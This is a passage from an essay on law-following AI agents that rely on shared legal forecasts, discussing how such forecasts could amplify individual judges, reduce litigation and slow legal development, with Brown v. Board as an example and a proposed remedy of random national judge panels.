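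Separate lawyers also make mistakes, but not all the same ones. If agents shared a forecast that took account of who the judges are, one appointment would also immediately affect every payroll in the circuit. Presidents and senators already fight over judgeships because of the cases judges will decide, and they would have more reason to if an appointment changed agents' behaviour before any case was heard.

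O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single district judge's ruling could change how every law-following agent reads the law. They expect pressure on judges to grow as agents do more important work. Even if every judge acted in good faith, such a system would amplify individual judges' unusual views and mistakes. A judge could have this influence without any formal rule granting it. Her decision on face scans would not bind another court, but it might move a shared forecast from 49 to 51 percent.

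One suggested remedy is to have a panel of district judges, drawn at random from the whole country, hear disputes about the law governing law-following AI agents first. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels first. A national draw would remove most of the benefit of choosing where to sue, and the only advance information about the first judges would be the makeup of the federal bench as a whole.

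Shared forecasts could also affect which questions reach a court. If every agent withholds the pay, some workers will probably sue and the courts may settle the question. If every agent pays, no worker has a reason to sue, and the question could stay open for years while employers treat the forecast as law. With a 30 percent threshold, they would all follow a reading that the courts would probably reject. The workshop participants were similarly concerned that automated compliance can apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected.

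Stiglitz worries about this loss of cases more generally. He expects better forecasts to help people comply with the law and settle disputes, but he thinks relying on them too heavily would slow the law's development. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Before then, the Court had grown stricter about equality between separate facilities but had avoided reconsidering *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed segregation. Even Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the families, doubted that he had a majority. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on past decisions would probably have predicted that the families would lose.

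The families sued anyway. Stiglitz accepts that some people will always bring cases against the odds, but he fears that fewer will. *Brown* does not clearly favour either a judge-blind or a judge-weighted forecast. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died before the Court decided the case, and Earl Warren replaced him, so a forecaster who followed the Court's membership might have seen that the families' chances had improved. But one who knew only that a Republican president had appointed Warren would have badly underestimated how liberal he would be.

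Most legal change is less dramatic than *Brown*. Stiglitz thinks courts learn mainly from ordinary cases in which they distinguish an earlier decision because the facts differ. A court might hold that a four-minute scan is work and later decide that a ten-second fingerprint check is not. If agents persuade everyone to settle or comply, judges will write fewer of these opinions. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts and so had fewer chances to develop that law. Forecasts would also get worse, because models would have fewer and older decisions to learn from.

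Judges might also start following the forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts said that it might take "a great deal of courage" for a judge to go against a confident algorithmic prediction. A forecast could also influence a ruling indirectly. In the face-scan example, if every employer pays because the agents expect workers to win, a judge who eventually hears a case may see that the whole industry treats scans as work and rule accordingly. The forecast would then look accurate even if it had helped cause the ruling.

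Proponents of law-following AI do not want agents that never challenge an accepted reading of the law. Kolt and colleagues warn that such agents could create problems of their own, and O'Keefe and colleagues think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. An agent could leave room for a challenge when the question is open and the harm is easy to repair. The call centre might withhold the disputed $2.42 a week, tell its workers what it is doing and why so that they can sue, and set the money aside for back pay in case they win.
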